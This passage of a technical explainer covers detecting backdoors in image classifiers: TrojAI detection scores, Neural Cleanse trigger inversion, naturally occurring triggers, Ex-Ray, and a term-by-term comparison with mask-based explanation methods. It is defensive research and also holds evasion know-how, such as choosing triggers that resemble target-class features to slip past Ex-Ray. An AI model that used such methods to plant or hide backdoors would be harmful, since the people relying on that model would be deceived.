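| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The gap between Purdue and Indiana shows how much the results depend on the implementation. A high AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the cutoff. In August 2020, Indiana's detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, so some of its wrong predictions must have been extremely confident. Predicting 50 percent for every model would have given a cross-entropy of 0.69.

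These scores don't measure the anomaly index either. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, recovers several candidate triggers per model and records their shape, their colour, the number of separate pieces and how reliably they change labels. A second neural network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, uses these features to judge the suspect model. The method thus compares the suspect model with other models instead of comparing its classes with each other. This avoids the two-class problem but requires a collection of similar models. SRI found that accuracy rose by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Teams could also resubmit about every 12 hours and tune their programs to the hidden test set. An inspector with a single model from an unfamiliar source will probably do worse.

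Detection was also harder for models with few classes in an object-detection round of February 2023. The better detectors correctly classified 83 percent of models with six or more classes and 73 percent of models with fewer. Several of these detectors did not compare trigger sizes, so the anomaly index cannot fully explain the difference.

Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the programme's rounds. It held up better than statistical analysis of the weights as models grew. They warn that it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same target class, or when a trigger looks like an ordinary feature of the data, and they recommend combining it with other methods. Their analysis of the December 2020 round supports this. A classifier they trained on the outputs of detectors from three teams had an average cross-entropy 0.08 to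 0.23 lower than that of classifiers restricted to one team's detectors.

### Small triggers that nobody planted

An outlier test can at best show that a class has an unusually small trigger, not that someone put it there. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a separate study from the mask-free search, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Forty were image classifiers for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and most of the rest were language models. The study found at least one natural trigger in every model and 315 in total, whereas existing scanners found at most 65.

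The total of 315 includes many kinds of change besides patches, such as filters and slight distortions of the whole image, but some natural triggers are the kind Neural Cleanse is designed to find. In VGG16, a widely used ImageNet network, Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9 percent of the image, that sent 93.82 percent of the 50,000 validation images to one class. A planted patch in a poisoned ImageNet model they use for comparison covered 4.6 percent of the image. Natural triggers can therefore be smaller than planted ones, even though clean classes are expected to need much larger changes.

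Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the network's architecture and the training procedure. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a shortcut reflects a real pattern in the data, but anyone can exploit it by adding the associated feature to another image.

The effect on the anomaly index depends on how many classes have natural triggers. If the triggers of sizes 60, 62 and 65 in the ten-class example above are replaced with natural triggers of sizes 14, 16 and 20, the median is still 69, but the MAD rises to 10. All four small triggers then have an index between 3.3 and 3.8, so the index does not single out the planted one, of size 12. If the class at 68 also has a natural trigger, of size 24, half of the classes have small triggers. The median drops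 to 47, the MAD rises to 29.5, and the index of the planted trigger falls to 0.8, so the test does not flag the model. The test assumes that most classes are unaffected, which Wang and colleagues state explicitly for planted triggers.

### How often natural triggers caused false alarms in TrojAI

The TrojAI test team took each competing team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. Such models made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1 to 3 percent in the other three. A shared mistake doesn't prove that a model has a natural trigger, so the team called these models candidates.

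In several rounds, the candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images to make a model resistant to them) than other clean models. Yet the test team had used such training partly to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart, and the Purdue team reported that natural triggers were common without it, as in August 2020. The pattern among the candidates did not appear in every round, and Reese and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

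The test team then searched for natural triggers directly, using the models from September 2022. They optimized patches of several sizes, on the traffic sign or in the background, with five attempts per model and type of patch. Large patches worked on both clean and backdoored models. The most informative patches covered 5 to 15 percent of the sign, like the planted polygons. Some of these reproduced a planted trigger. None of the others succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The pattern mattered as well as the size, since small patches that contained random noise or showed an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

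Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of attack from natural ones, and that natural triggers do not seem to have distorted the programme's scores. The experiment supports this for the September 2022 round, but that round had only one candidate among 108 clean models, the lowest share of all twelve rounds. The experiment provides little evidence about June 2020, when 7 of 50 clean models fooled at least half of the teams. The VGG16 patch also shows that a trigger can succeed more than 80 percent of the time on a normally trained model, at least when the model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

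### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

A high success rate is a useful but unreliable sign of a planted trigger. ODSCAN, Purdue's method for object detectors, often recovers planted triggers imperfectly, with success rates of 50 to 70 percent, and patches optimized against clean detectors can exceed 50 percent too. ODSCAN therefore also considers the model's confidence in each detected object.

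Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, examines what a trigger does inside the network. Suppose the search has found a trigger that turns stop signs into speed limits. Ex-Ray proceeds in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons in one layer that accounts for the difference between the two classes. Swapping the activity of these neurons between stop-sign and speed-limit images must swap the model's answers in both directions.
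2. Find the corresponding set for stop signs with and without the trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap substantially, treat the trigger as natural.

Ex-Ray is based on the idea that a natural trigger works by imitating features that distinguish the classes, while a planted trigger works differently. Reese and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and of another scanner, ABS, by 17 to 41 percent. However, an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles features of the target class, and Ex-Ray might then misclassify it as natural.

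### False alarm or real weakness

Wang and colleagues do not consider their 24 false flags a practical problem. They argue that the flagged classes really are easier to attack than the others, so the flags are a useful warning, and that repairing the model can fix these weaknesses along with the backdoor. Tao and colleagues go further and define a backdoor vulnerability without regard to how it arose. They compare natural triggers to software bugs, which attackers can exploit whether or not a programmer introduced them deliberately.

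Reese and colleagues distinguish natural vulnerabilities from deliberately inserted backdoors. They avoid the term "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent, and a weakness in a model does not show that anyone has used it. The programme's scoring counted it as an error when a detector called a clean model backdoored, whatever the detector had found in it. Reese and colleagues still accept that natural vulnerabilities can be dangerous. One of their examples is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base so that the classifier labels the base a school.

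Both positions are reasonable, but for different purposes. An inspector checking whether a supplier tampered with a model should treat a natural trigger as a false alarm, since acting on it would mean accusing an honest supplier. The same trigger is a real weakness when deciding whether the model is safe to use, and its size and success rate then matter much more than its origin.

It also matters who can exploit the trigger. The person who planted a trigger already knows it, but anyone else has to find one. Tao and colleagues assume that such an attacker has the model and a few sample images, which are easy to get for models that anyone can download, like the ones they studied. If a company keeps its model private, outsiders will find it much harder to search for a natural trigger, but a supplier who planted a trigger can still use it.

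## Learning a mask that explains one prediction

The search for a mask explanation uses a single image and the class the model assigned to it, while trigger recovery uses a sample of clean images and goes through every class in turn. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to changes in its input. They fix the fill beforehand and learn only the mask.

### Deletion and preservation

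In this section, as in Fong and Vedaldi's formulas, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it. Let $x_0$ be the image, $\Phi(x_0; m)$ the image after masking, and $f_c$ the model's probability for the class $c$ that needs explaining. The deletion mask solves

$$\min_{m}\;\; \lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

The first term is the size of the removed region, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The total is low only if removing a small region makes the score collapse, so the deletion mask answers the question: *what would have to disappear for the model to stop giving this answer?* The preservation mask solves

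$$\min_{m}\;\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

Now the penalty falls on the region that stays, and a high score lowers the total. The question becomes: *how little of the image would have been enough?*

Suppose a photograph shows two identical cups, each covering 10 percent of the image. The model gives "cup" a probability of 0.95 when both are visible, 0.93 when one is, and 0.02 when neither is. The background doesn't affect these probabilities, and $\lambda$ is set so that a region covering the whole image has a penalty of 1.

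| Cups left visible | Score | Deletion total | Preservation total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0 + 0.95 = 0.95 | 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75 |
| One | 0.93 | 0.10 + 0.93 = 1.03 | 0.10 − 0.93 = **−0.83** |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.02 = **0.22** | 0 − 0.02 = −0.02 |

The deletion mask removes both cups, because the model would still recognize a cup if one remained. The preservation mask keeps only one, because keeping the second would add just 0.02 to the score but 0.10 to the penalty. If the model needed two things together, such as both wheels to recognize a bicycle, the deletion mask would remove one wheel and the preservation mask would keep both.

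The same thing happens with real photographs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a preservation method called SEAMS and shows its masks for fourteen images with several objects of the same class, such as strawberries in a basket. The masks concentrate on one or a few of the objects. Someone who looked only at such a mask might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the others.

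Another option is to reward both a high score inside the region and a low score outside it. In the example, this selects both cups. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a combined objective of this kind in a method called MaRC. The paper also shows that the mask depends on the choice of score. For an animal photograph, using the usual probabilities, which depend on all the classes, gave a mask that covered only the head and tail, the parts that set this animal apart from similar ones. With a score that mostly ignored the competing classes, the mask also covered other parts that were evidence for the right class.

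### Choosing the fill

No fill simply removes information, because the model always receives a complete image. A constant colour can hide an object, but it also adds a flat patch with sharp edges. It has no effect where the image already has that colour, so the mask values there are meaningless, as Brinner and Zarrieß point out. Noise adds a texture of its own. Blur adds the least, but leaves coarse shapes and colours behind. Fong and Vedaldi normally use a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. (Their printed formula for blur has the mask the wrong way round, so that 1 blurs a pixel instead of keeping it.)

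*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the only way to remove features consistently with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the missing features could take, given the ones that remain. For a photograph, this would mean filling the removed region with many plausible completions. Using a blur or a grey patch instead takes much less computation.

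SEAMS shows how much a mask can depend on its fill. Trędowicz and colleagues optimized masks against a background made of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the image, then tested them with other fills. On ten images, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) gave the correct class an average probability of 0.93 with a plain blur around the kept region and 0.68 with grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a bird, the probability fell from 1.00 to 0.26, so the region in that mask was enough only together with a blurred view of its surroundings.

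SEAMS includes a distorted copy in its background to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. MaRC instead averages its objective over several fills, so a mask that depends on one of them scores worse. Both approaches reduce an explanation's dependence on the fill but don't eliminate it.

### Why the plain search finds artifacts

The deletion objective rewards any change that lowers the score, whether or not it removes evidence. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a full-resolution mask has 50,176 adjustable values, enough to draw new edges and textures by mixing the image with its fill. Training on natural images does little to control how a network responds to such patterns. Some of them lower the score with much less masking than hiding the object would take, so the search finds something close to an adversarial example.

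Fong and Vedaldi show two cases with GoogLeNet, an image classifier. In one, the search used all three fills together and produced a mask with structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In the other, it used a constant colour on a photograph of a pole against the sky, and the mask placed sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole. Both masks met the objective, because GoogLeNet no longer recognized either image. As an explanation, however, the second mask would suggest that the model had used the sky to recognize the pole.

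Constant colours and noise cause this problem more readily than blur, because they create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi add three safeguards:

- **A small mask.** The search adjusts a mask of 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges eightfold and smooths. With 784 values instead of 50,176, it cannot draw fine swirls.
- **Total variation.** This penalty discourages the jagged shapes that are still possible on the small mask.
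- **Random jitter.** At each step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels relative to the mask. A pattern that must line up exactly with the rim of a cup stops working, while a region that covers the whole cup still covers most of it.

With these changes, the deletion objective becomes

$$\min_{m}\;\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_{u}\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau); m)\big)\Big]$$

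The middle term is the total variation, with differences raised to the power $\beta$, and the last is the average score over random shifts $\tau$. The safeguards make artifacts less likely but don't rule them out. Fong and Vedaldi's listed settings for the sky example already include total variation at its usual weight, so that penalty was evidently not enough to prevent artifacts with a constant fill. The masks also often missed very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the terms for size and total variation.

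### Settings and the test of minimality

Fong and Vedaldi used these settings unless they stated otherwise:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Score | GoogLeNet's probability for the class |
| Fill | Blur, standard deviation 10 pixels |
| Mask | 28 by 28, enlarged 8 times, smoothed with a standard deviation of 5 |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.1, 300 steps |
| Weight on size, $\lambda_1$ | 0.0001 |
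| Weight on total variation, $\lambda_2$ | 0.01, with $\beta = 3$ |
| Jitter | 0 to 3 pixels |

The small weight on size multiplies a sum over 784 values, so the penalty is 0.078 for removing the whole image and about 0.008 for removing a tenth of it. The search therefore enlarges the removed region by a tenth of the image whenever this lowers the probability by more than 0.008.

The search starts with the smallest circular mask in the centre of the image that achieves 99 percent of the drop in score caused by blurring everything. In the example with two cups, hiding one cup raises the deletion total from 0.95 to 1.03, so a search that started with the untouched image could get stuck there. Starting with both cups hidden avoids this problem, because the search only has to shrink the mask.

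To test whether the masks were small, Fong and Vedaldi compared them with the heatmaps of other explanation methods. They thresholded each map at eleven levels, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the inside of the box and measured the score again. They then recorded the smallest box that reduced the score by at least 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent. On average, the learned masks gave the smallest boxes for all four reductions.

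This result partly follows from how the masks were made. The search looked for small regions whose blurring lowers GoogLeNet's score, and the test measures the same thing on the same network. In a more independent check, Fong and Vedaldi simplified the masks into black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with each of the three fills. The scores fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur.

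Anyone can also check a mask by editing the image. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, possibly because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

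### Extremal perturbations

The weights remain a problem, because they trade quantities with no common unit. In the cup example, lowering the penalty for a full image from 1 to 0.1 would make the preservation mask keep both cups instead of one. Nothing in the photograph or the model says which weight is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area of the mask and maximize the score alone:

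$$m_a = \underset{m \,:\, \|m\|_1 = aN}{\arg\max}\; f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big), \qquad a^* = \min\big\{a : f_c(\Phi(x_0; m_a)) \geq f_0\big\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the share of the image to keep, and $f_c$ is now the class score before it is converted to a probability. The search runs once for each of several values of $a$, from 5 to 80 percent. The explanation is the mask for the smallest area $a^*$ at which the class score reaches a threshold $f_0$, normally the score of the original image.

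The explainer still has to choose a threshold, but that choice now has a clear meaning. In the cup example, one cup is enough at a threshold of 0.90, but the mask needs both cups if the threshold is the original score of 0.95.

To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Take a mask of five pixels with a target area of 40 percent, so the ideal list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 has a penalty of 0.10. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same size, 2, but a penalty of 1.20. The constraint thus discourages the faint, diffuse masks that a plain size penalty allows. The penalty has its own weight, but Fong and colleagues simply make it as large as the computation permits.

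The program builds a smooth mask by spreading each value on a coarse grid into a soft-edged disc. Where discs overlap, the mask takes approximately the highest value. This keeps the centres of small regions fully visible, whereas ordinary blurring would pull those regions below 1.

This removes the hyperparameters that balance score, size and smoothness. Fong and colleagues write that it removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimization, but the user still chooses the threshold, the list of areas, the width of the discs and the strength of the blur. The method also takes more computation, since it runs 1,600 steps for each of six areas. That makes 9,600 steps, 32 times as many as in 2017.

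By definition, no smaller region can reach the threshold, so one mask would describe a whole family of changes to the image. In practice, gradient descent may miss the best mask for a given area, and the program tries only a few areas, so the result shows that a region of this size is enough but doesn't prove that every smaller one would fail. The searches were at least consistent with each other, since the score never fell as the area grew towards $a^*$ for 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation images.

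Fong and colleagues also tested the method with the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a heatmap lies on the named object. With the network VGG16 and photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, extremal perturbations succeeded 88.0 percent of the time and Grad-CAM, a method based on the activity of a late layer, 86.6 percent. On the harder COCO photographs, Grad-CAM did better, with 54.2 percent against 51.5 percent. The game measures agreement with people about where the object is, so a map that correctly pointed to the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph would count as a miss.

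### Other ways to explain by removing input

Covert and colleagues place these methods in a family of 26 that explain a model by removing parts of its input. They differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they study and how they summarize the effect. Extremal perturbations remove pixels by blurring, study a single prediction and return one valuable set of pixels. Many others score every feature. RISE, for example, applies many random masks to the image and averages the model's outputs to score each pixel. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes, this requires no gradients, so RISE also works when the explainer can only query the model.

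RISE and the mask searches described above start again for each image. Another approach trains a second network to predict the mask, so most of the computation happens during training. Fong and colleagues mention an early version that built on the 2017 masks. Recent examples include *P-TAME* (2025) and *Learn to Rank* (2026). *Learn to Rank* keeps a large pretrained vision transformer fixed and trains only a small decoder to produce the map. When a second network predicts the mask, the explanation also depends on what that network has learned, so an error in the map may not come from the classifier.

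### Newer masks

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the shape of the mask even further, replacing the grid of mask values with one smooth closed curve around a movable centre. The standard setup describes the curve with 13 numbers, so the mask cannot form swirls or scattered dots. On 100 COCO photographs with a vision transformer, 65 percent of the explanation's mass lay inside the annotated objects, compared with 54 percent for extremal perturbations. On ImageNet with the older network ResNet-50, extremal perturbations did slightly better, at 81 percent compared with 78. The curve also fits long objects poorly and cannot leave a hole in the middle.

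MaRC allows more detailed masks. For each pixel, it learns how far that pixel's value spreads to its neighbours, so a mask can be smooth in one place and sharp in another. Brinner and Zarrieß compared it with the 2017 masks on 500 ImageNet images. When a vision transformer was given only the highest-ranked pixels, the probability of the correct class fell by an average of 0.14 with MaRC and 0.17 with the older masks. When those pixels were removed instead, it fell by 0.60 with MaRC and 0.57 with the older masks. MaRC was modestly better on both measures. It takes about a minute per image.

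*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which also fixes the amount of image to keep but searches without gradients. TRACE divides an image into about 64 regions and randomly samples sets containing a fixed number of them. It then makes the regions in the best sets more likely to be sampled in the next round. Scoring whole sets can reveal regions that help only in combination.

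TRACE has also been applied to models that answer questions about images. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B only the regions TRACE selected corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers. The older mask method iGOS++ corrected 196, even though it could try a series of masks for each image. TRACE searches directly for regions that produce a chosen response, so its success shows that the masks are useful for correcting answers, but is weaker evidence about what caused the original mistakes.

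### Judging masks on vision transformers

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods on a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They used the ROAD test, which replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours to avoid the artificial look of a grey patch. The table gives the average probability of the correct class. DAVE is a recent gradient-based method for vision transformers.

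| Method | Only the top 10 percent of pixels kept (higher is better) | Top pixels removed first, average over the run (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 44.4 |

SEAMS is far ahead at preserving the prediction, but iGOS++ is better at destroying it. The two cups suggest one reason, since a mask that keeps a single cup gives little information about what else to remove. A ranking based on only one of these tests would therefore favour methods whose objective matches that test.

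The first column also favours scattered masks, because ROAD can largely rebuild an image from scattered pixels but not from one compact region. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of pixels, scattered over the image, a smaller vision transformer still gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6 percent. The average was 58.8 percent with SEAMS and 13.5 percent with a solid box in the centre. The low score for extremal perturbations may therefore be partly due to their compact shape. None of these tests has a known right answer, which is one reason researchers have also tested explanations on planted triggers.

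SEAMS masks reflect the particular model. For the same image and network, two runs with different random seeds produced masks whose overlap was about 60 percent of their combined area. The overlap was 13 percent between masks for a vision transformer and masks for a convolutional network.

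## The two optimization problems compared term by term

Trigger inversion and mask explanations use the same formula to combine an image with a fill, and both penalize the size of the mask. The match is easy to miss because the two methods' masks follow opposite conventions.

### One notation for both

Let $k$ be the explanation's keep mask, $\varphi$ its fixed fill and $x_0$ the image. Define $m = 1 - k$, so that 1 means "replace" in both methods. The explanation's blending formula and size penalty become

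$$k\cdot x_0 + (1-k)\cdot\varphi = (1-m)\cdot x_0 + m\cdot\varphi, \qquad \lambda\,\|1-k\|_1 = \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first is the stamping formula of Neural Cleanse with $\varphi$ in place of the learned pattern $\Delta$, and the second is its penalty on mask size. Total variation does not change at all, because it depends only on the differences between neighbouring values. The two problems can now stand side by side:

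$$\text{inversion:}\quad \min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} -\log f_t\big((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_{m}\; f_c\big((1-m)\cdot x_0 + m\cdot\varphi\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\text{TV}(m)$$

Here $f_t$ is the probability of the candidate target class and $f_c$ that of the class to be explained.

The formulas match exactly for a constant colour and for noise, but for blur they match only where the mask is 0 or 1. Where the mask is 0.5, for example, Fong and Vedaldi blur the pixel with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, half the 10 used for full blur, instead of mixing the sharp pixel with a fully blurred one.

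The preservation mask also fits the stamping formula. The masked image is $(1-k)\cdot\varphi + k\cdot x_0$, so the photograph $x_0$ is now the pattern and the blurred background $\varphi$ is the image that receives it. A preservation mask therefore selects the smallest piece of a photograph that works as a trigger for the photograph's own class on a blurred background.

### The four differences

| | Trigger inversion | Deletion mask |
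|---|---|---|
| Fill | Learned together with the mask | Fixed in advance |
| Images | One mask for many clean images | One mask for each image |
| Direction | Towards a chosen class | Away from the current class |
| Smoothing | None | Strong |

**Fill.** A fixed fill is meant only to remove evidence, while a learned fill can also add evidence for another class. On a 32 by 32 colour image, learning the fill adds 3,072 variables to the mask's 1,024.

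Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, came close to a controlled test of this difference. Like Neural Cleanse, they searched for one mask per class that makes the network assign many images of other classes to that class. But they filled the mask from a fixed image, which they call a canvas, often a photograph of a member of the class. They present the result as a picture of what the network has learned about the class. On ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the masks picked out shapes related to the object. A pattern covering 5 percent of the image made the network assign images of other classes to the target class about 60 percent as often as it recognized real members of that class.

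Zhao and colleagues then let the search change the canvas as well and left the other three terms unchanged. This gives the objective of Neural Cleanse. The patterns had been recognizable with a fixed canvas. With a learned one, parts of objects were still visible for CIFAR-10, such as a deer's antlers, but no meaningful pattern remained for ImageNet, where most of the chosen pixels lay in the four corners of the image.

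**Images.** A shared mask has to work on every image in the sample, so it can't depend on the details of one photograph. It must also be at least as large as the smallest working mask for each image. The random jitter in mask explanations is a small step towards sharing, since the mask has to work on several shifted copies of the same photograph.

**Direction.** Moving away from a class leaves the destination open. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, a deletion mask may lower it by raising "dog", "fox" or many classes slightly. With only two classes there is nowhere else to go:

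$$f_c = 1 - f_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log f_t = -\log(1-f_c)$$

$-\log(1-f_c)$ increases with $f_c$, so for a given image, fill and mask size, the same mask is best under either objective, and the two no longer differ in direction.

The logarithm still affects how much the search enlarges the mask for a given gain in probability. Raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.69, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by only 0.01. Both steps count equally in the deletion objective, so the same $\lambda$ can give masks of different sizes under the two objectives.

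**Smoothing.** Mask explanations need a smoothing penalty because optimizing a free-form mask on one image easily produces artifacts. When Zhao and colleagues added a total variation penalty to their search with a fixed canvas, the patterns became smoother but their main shapes hardly changed. The penalty probably had less effect there because sharing the mask across many images had already removed patterns that depend on one image.

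Inversion can also use a smoothness penalty. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) added one to Neural Cleanse in *TABOR* after seeing that many false triggers were scattered over the image. The penalty biases the search towards compact triggers, which makes it a poor choice if the attacker planted a scattered one.

### Changing one term at a time

Each procedure turns into something else when only one of its four terms changes:

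| Term changed | Starting from trigger inversion | Starting from a deletion mask |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | A class pattern cut from a fixed canvas, as in Zhao and colleagues | An adversarial patch for one image |
| Images | A sparse targeted adversarial example | A map of where the evidence for a class usually lies |
| Direction | A patch that makes most images lose their correct label | A counterfactual explanation |
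| Smoothing | A search that favours compact triggers | A mask prone to artifacts |

A sparse targeted adversarial example changes a few pixels of one image so that the model assigns it to a chosen class. Trigger inversion on a single image reduces to finding such an example. Conversely, sharing a deletion mask across images is useful only if the objects are aligned, as in passport photographs, because otherwise the evidence is in a different place in each image.

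A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different in the input for the model to predict another particular class. For instance, blurring the snow in a photograph labelled "wolf" might change the prediction to "husky". Most classes can't be produced with a fixed fill such as blur, because blurring parts of a wolf is unlikely to make the model predict "fire engine". A learned fill can produce almost any class, but the pattern it uses may mean nothing to a person.

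Covert and colleagues connect all explanations by removal to subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge a cause by imagining the situation without it. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Trigger inversion mostly works by adding something to images that did not contain it and checking the classifier's new answer. It also removes some information, because a patch hides whatever was underneath.

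### A model with five pixels

A very small model shows how much these differences matter. Its images have five pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it chooses the class with the higher score:

$$s_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_B = x_3 + x_4 + 3x_5$$

Clean A images are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and clean B images are (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The model classifies both correctly, by 2 to 0. Pixel 5 is black in every clean image, so its large weight never affects the result of a test on clean images. That weight is the backdoor, and a white pixel 5 is the trigger. The model classifies the triggered image (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) as B, by 3 to 2.

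Inversion towards B starts from clean A images, where B is 2 points behind. One unit of mask on pixel 5 with a white pattern gains 3 points, and a unit anywhere else gains at most 1. The cheapest trigger is therefore a mask value just over 2/3 on pixel 5:

$$3m > 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m > 0.67$$

Inversion towards A starts from clean B images and has no such shortcut. Whitening pixels 1 and 2 or blackening pixels 3 and 4 gains 1 point per unit, so the mask needs a total size of just over 2. The backdoored class has a trigger about a third as large as the other's. (With only two classes, the anomaly index could not use this difference.)

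The example can also show the effect of sharing a mask. If some A images were dimmer, say (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0), a mask value just over 0.4 would be enough for them. A trigger for all A images would still need 0.67, because it has to work on the hardest image too.

Now take a deletion mask with a black fill on a clean A image. Pixel 5 is already black, so covering it changes nothing and only adds to the penalty. The mask marks pixels 1 and 2, which is a correct explanation of the prediction and gives no hint of the backdoor. On the triggered image, the same method points straight at the trigger. Covering a share $m$ of pixel 5 leaves B with $3(1-m)$ points against 2 for A:

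$$3(1-m) < 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m > 0.33$$

| Search | Starting image | Fill | Smallest mask that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion towards B | Clean A | Learned | Just over 0.67, on pixel 5 |
| Inversion towards A | Clean B | Learned | Just over 2, on pixels 1 to 4 |
| Deletion | Clean A | Black | None: removing pixels 1 and 2 gives a 0–0 tie |
| Deletion | Triggered A | Black | Just over 0.33, on pixel 5 |
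| Deletion | Clean A | White | Just over 0.67, on pixel 5 |

Fong and Vedaldi tested adversarial examples, which are a real counterpart to the triggered image. They computed masks for the wrong label on 5,000 altered photographs. When they applied each mask to its photograph, the label the network had given the unaltered photograph returned to first place 40.64 percent of the time. They describe the usual search for adversarial examples as complementary to their own search.

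### Access to triggered images

A deletion mask with a black fill therefore reveals the backdoor only if someone supplies an image that contains the trigger, whereas inversion needs only clean images. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point more generally, arguing that tools that attribute a prediction to parts of an existing image can describe a model's behaviour only on features the user already has. The paper counts TABOR among the tools that instead synthesize features from scratch, and so treats trigger recovery as a form of interpretability research.

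The last row of the table is an exception. With a white fill, a deletion mask on a clean A image lands on pixel 5 because the fill itself introduces the trigger. A mask search therefore tests the features of its fill as well as those of the image. However, a fixed fill reveals the trigger this way only if it happens to match it. A white fill could reproduce a white square but not a picture of a flower. Learning the fill removes this reliance on chance.

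When a mask explanation starts from an image that already contains the trigger, the search only has to find where the trigger is, because the trigger's colours are in the image.

### Explanations as rules

In Fong and Vedaldi's framework, which covers both cases, an explanation is a rule that predicts a model's responses. They measure a rule's faithfulness by its expected error over a distribution of inputs. One possible rule is that rotating an image does not change the model's answer. To test it, one draws images at random, rotates them and counts how often the answer changes.

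Finding a good rule is then an ordinary learning problem. For a rule $Q$ and inputs $x_i$ drawn from a distribution $p(x)$, they write

$$\min_{Q}\;\; \lambda\,R(Q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(Q, x_i, f\big)$$

where $R$ favours simple rules that generalize beyond the sample and $L$ measures the rule's error on each input.

A trigger fits this definition closely, since it corresponds to the rule "the model classifies any image stamped with this pattern as $t$". The rule's error is the share of images for which it fails, or 1 minus the success rate. Neural Cleanse's objective also has the same form as the general one, with the mask size as $R$, the cross-entropy as a smooth substitute for the error, and the clean images as the sample.

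The framework also gives a reason to prefer small triggers apart from attackers' wish to hide them. For rotations, Fong and Vedaldi look for the largest angle at which the rule still holds, because a rule for large angles also covers smaller ones and so conveys more. A small mask corresponds to a large angle because it leaves more pixels free to vary. In a 1,024-pixel image of a traffic sign, a rule that fixes 16 pixels holds whatever the other 1,008 show, while one that fixes 800 leaves only 224 free.

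A deletion mask is also a rule, that removing a particular region will make the score for $c$ collapse, but it applies only to altered versions of one photograph. Covert and colleagues call an explanation local if it accounts for an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, and global if it describes the model's behaviour across the whole dataset. By these definitions, a mask is a local explanation and a trigger is a global one.

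### What a trigger leaves unexplained

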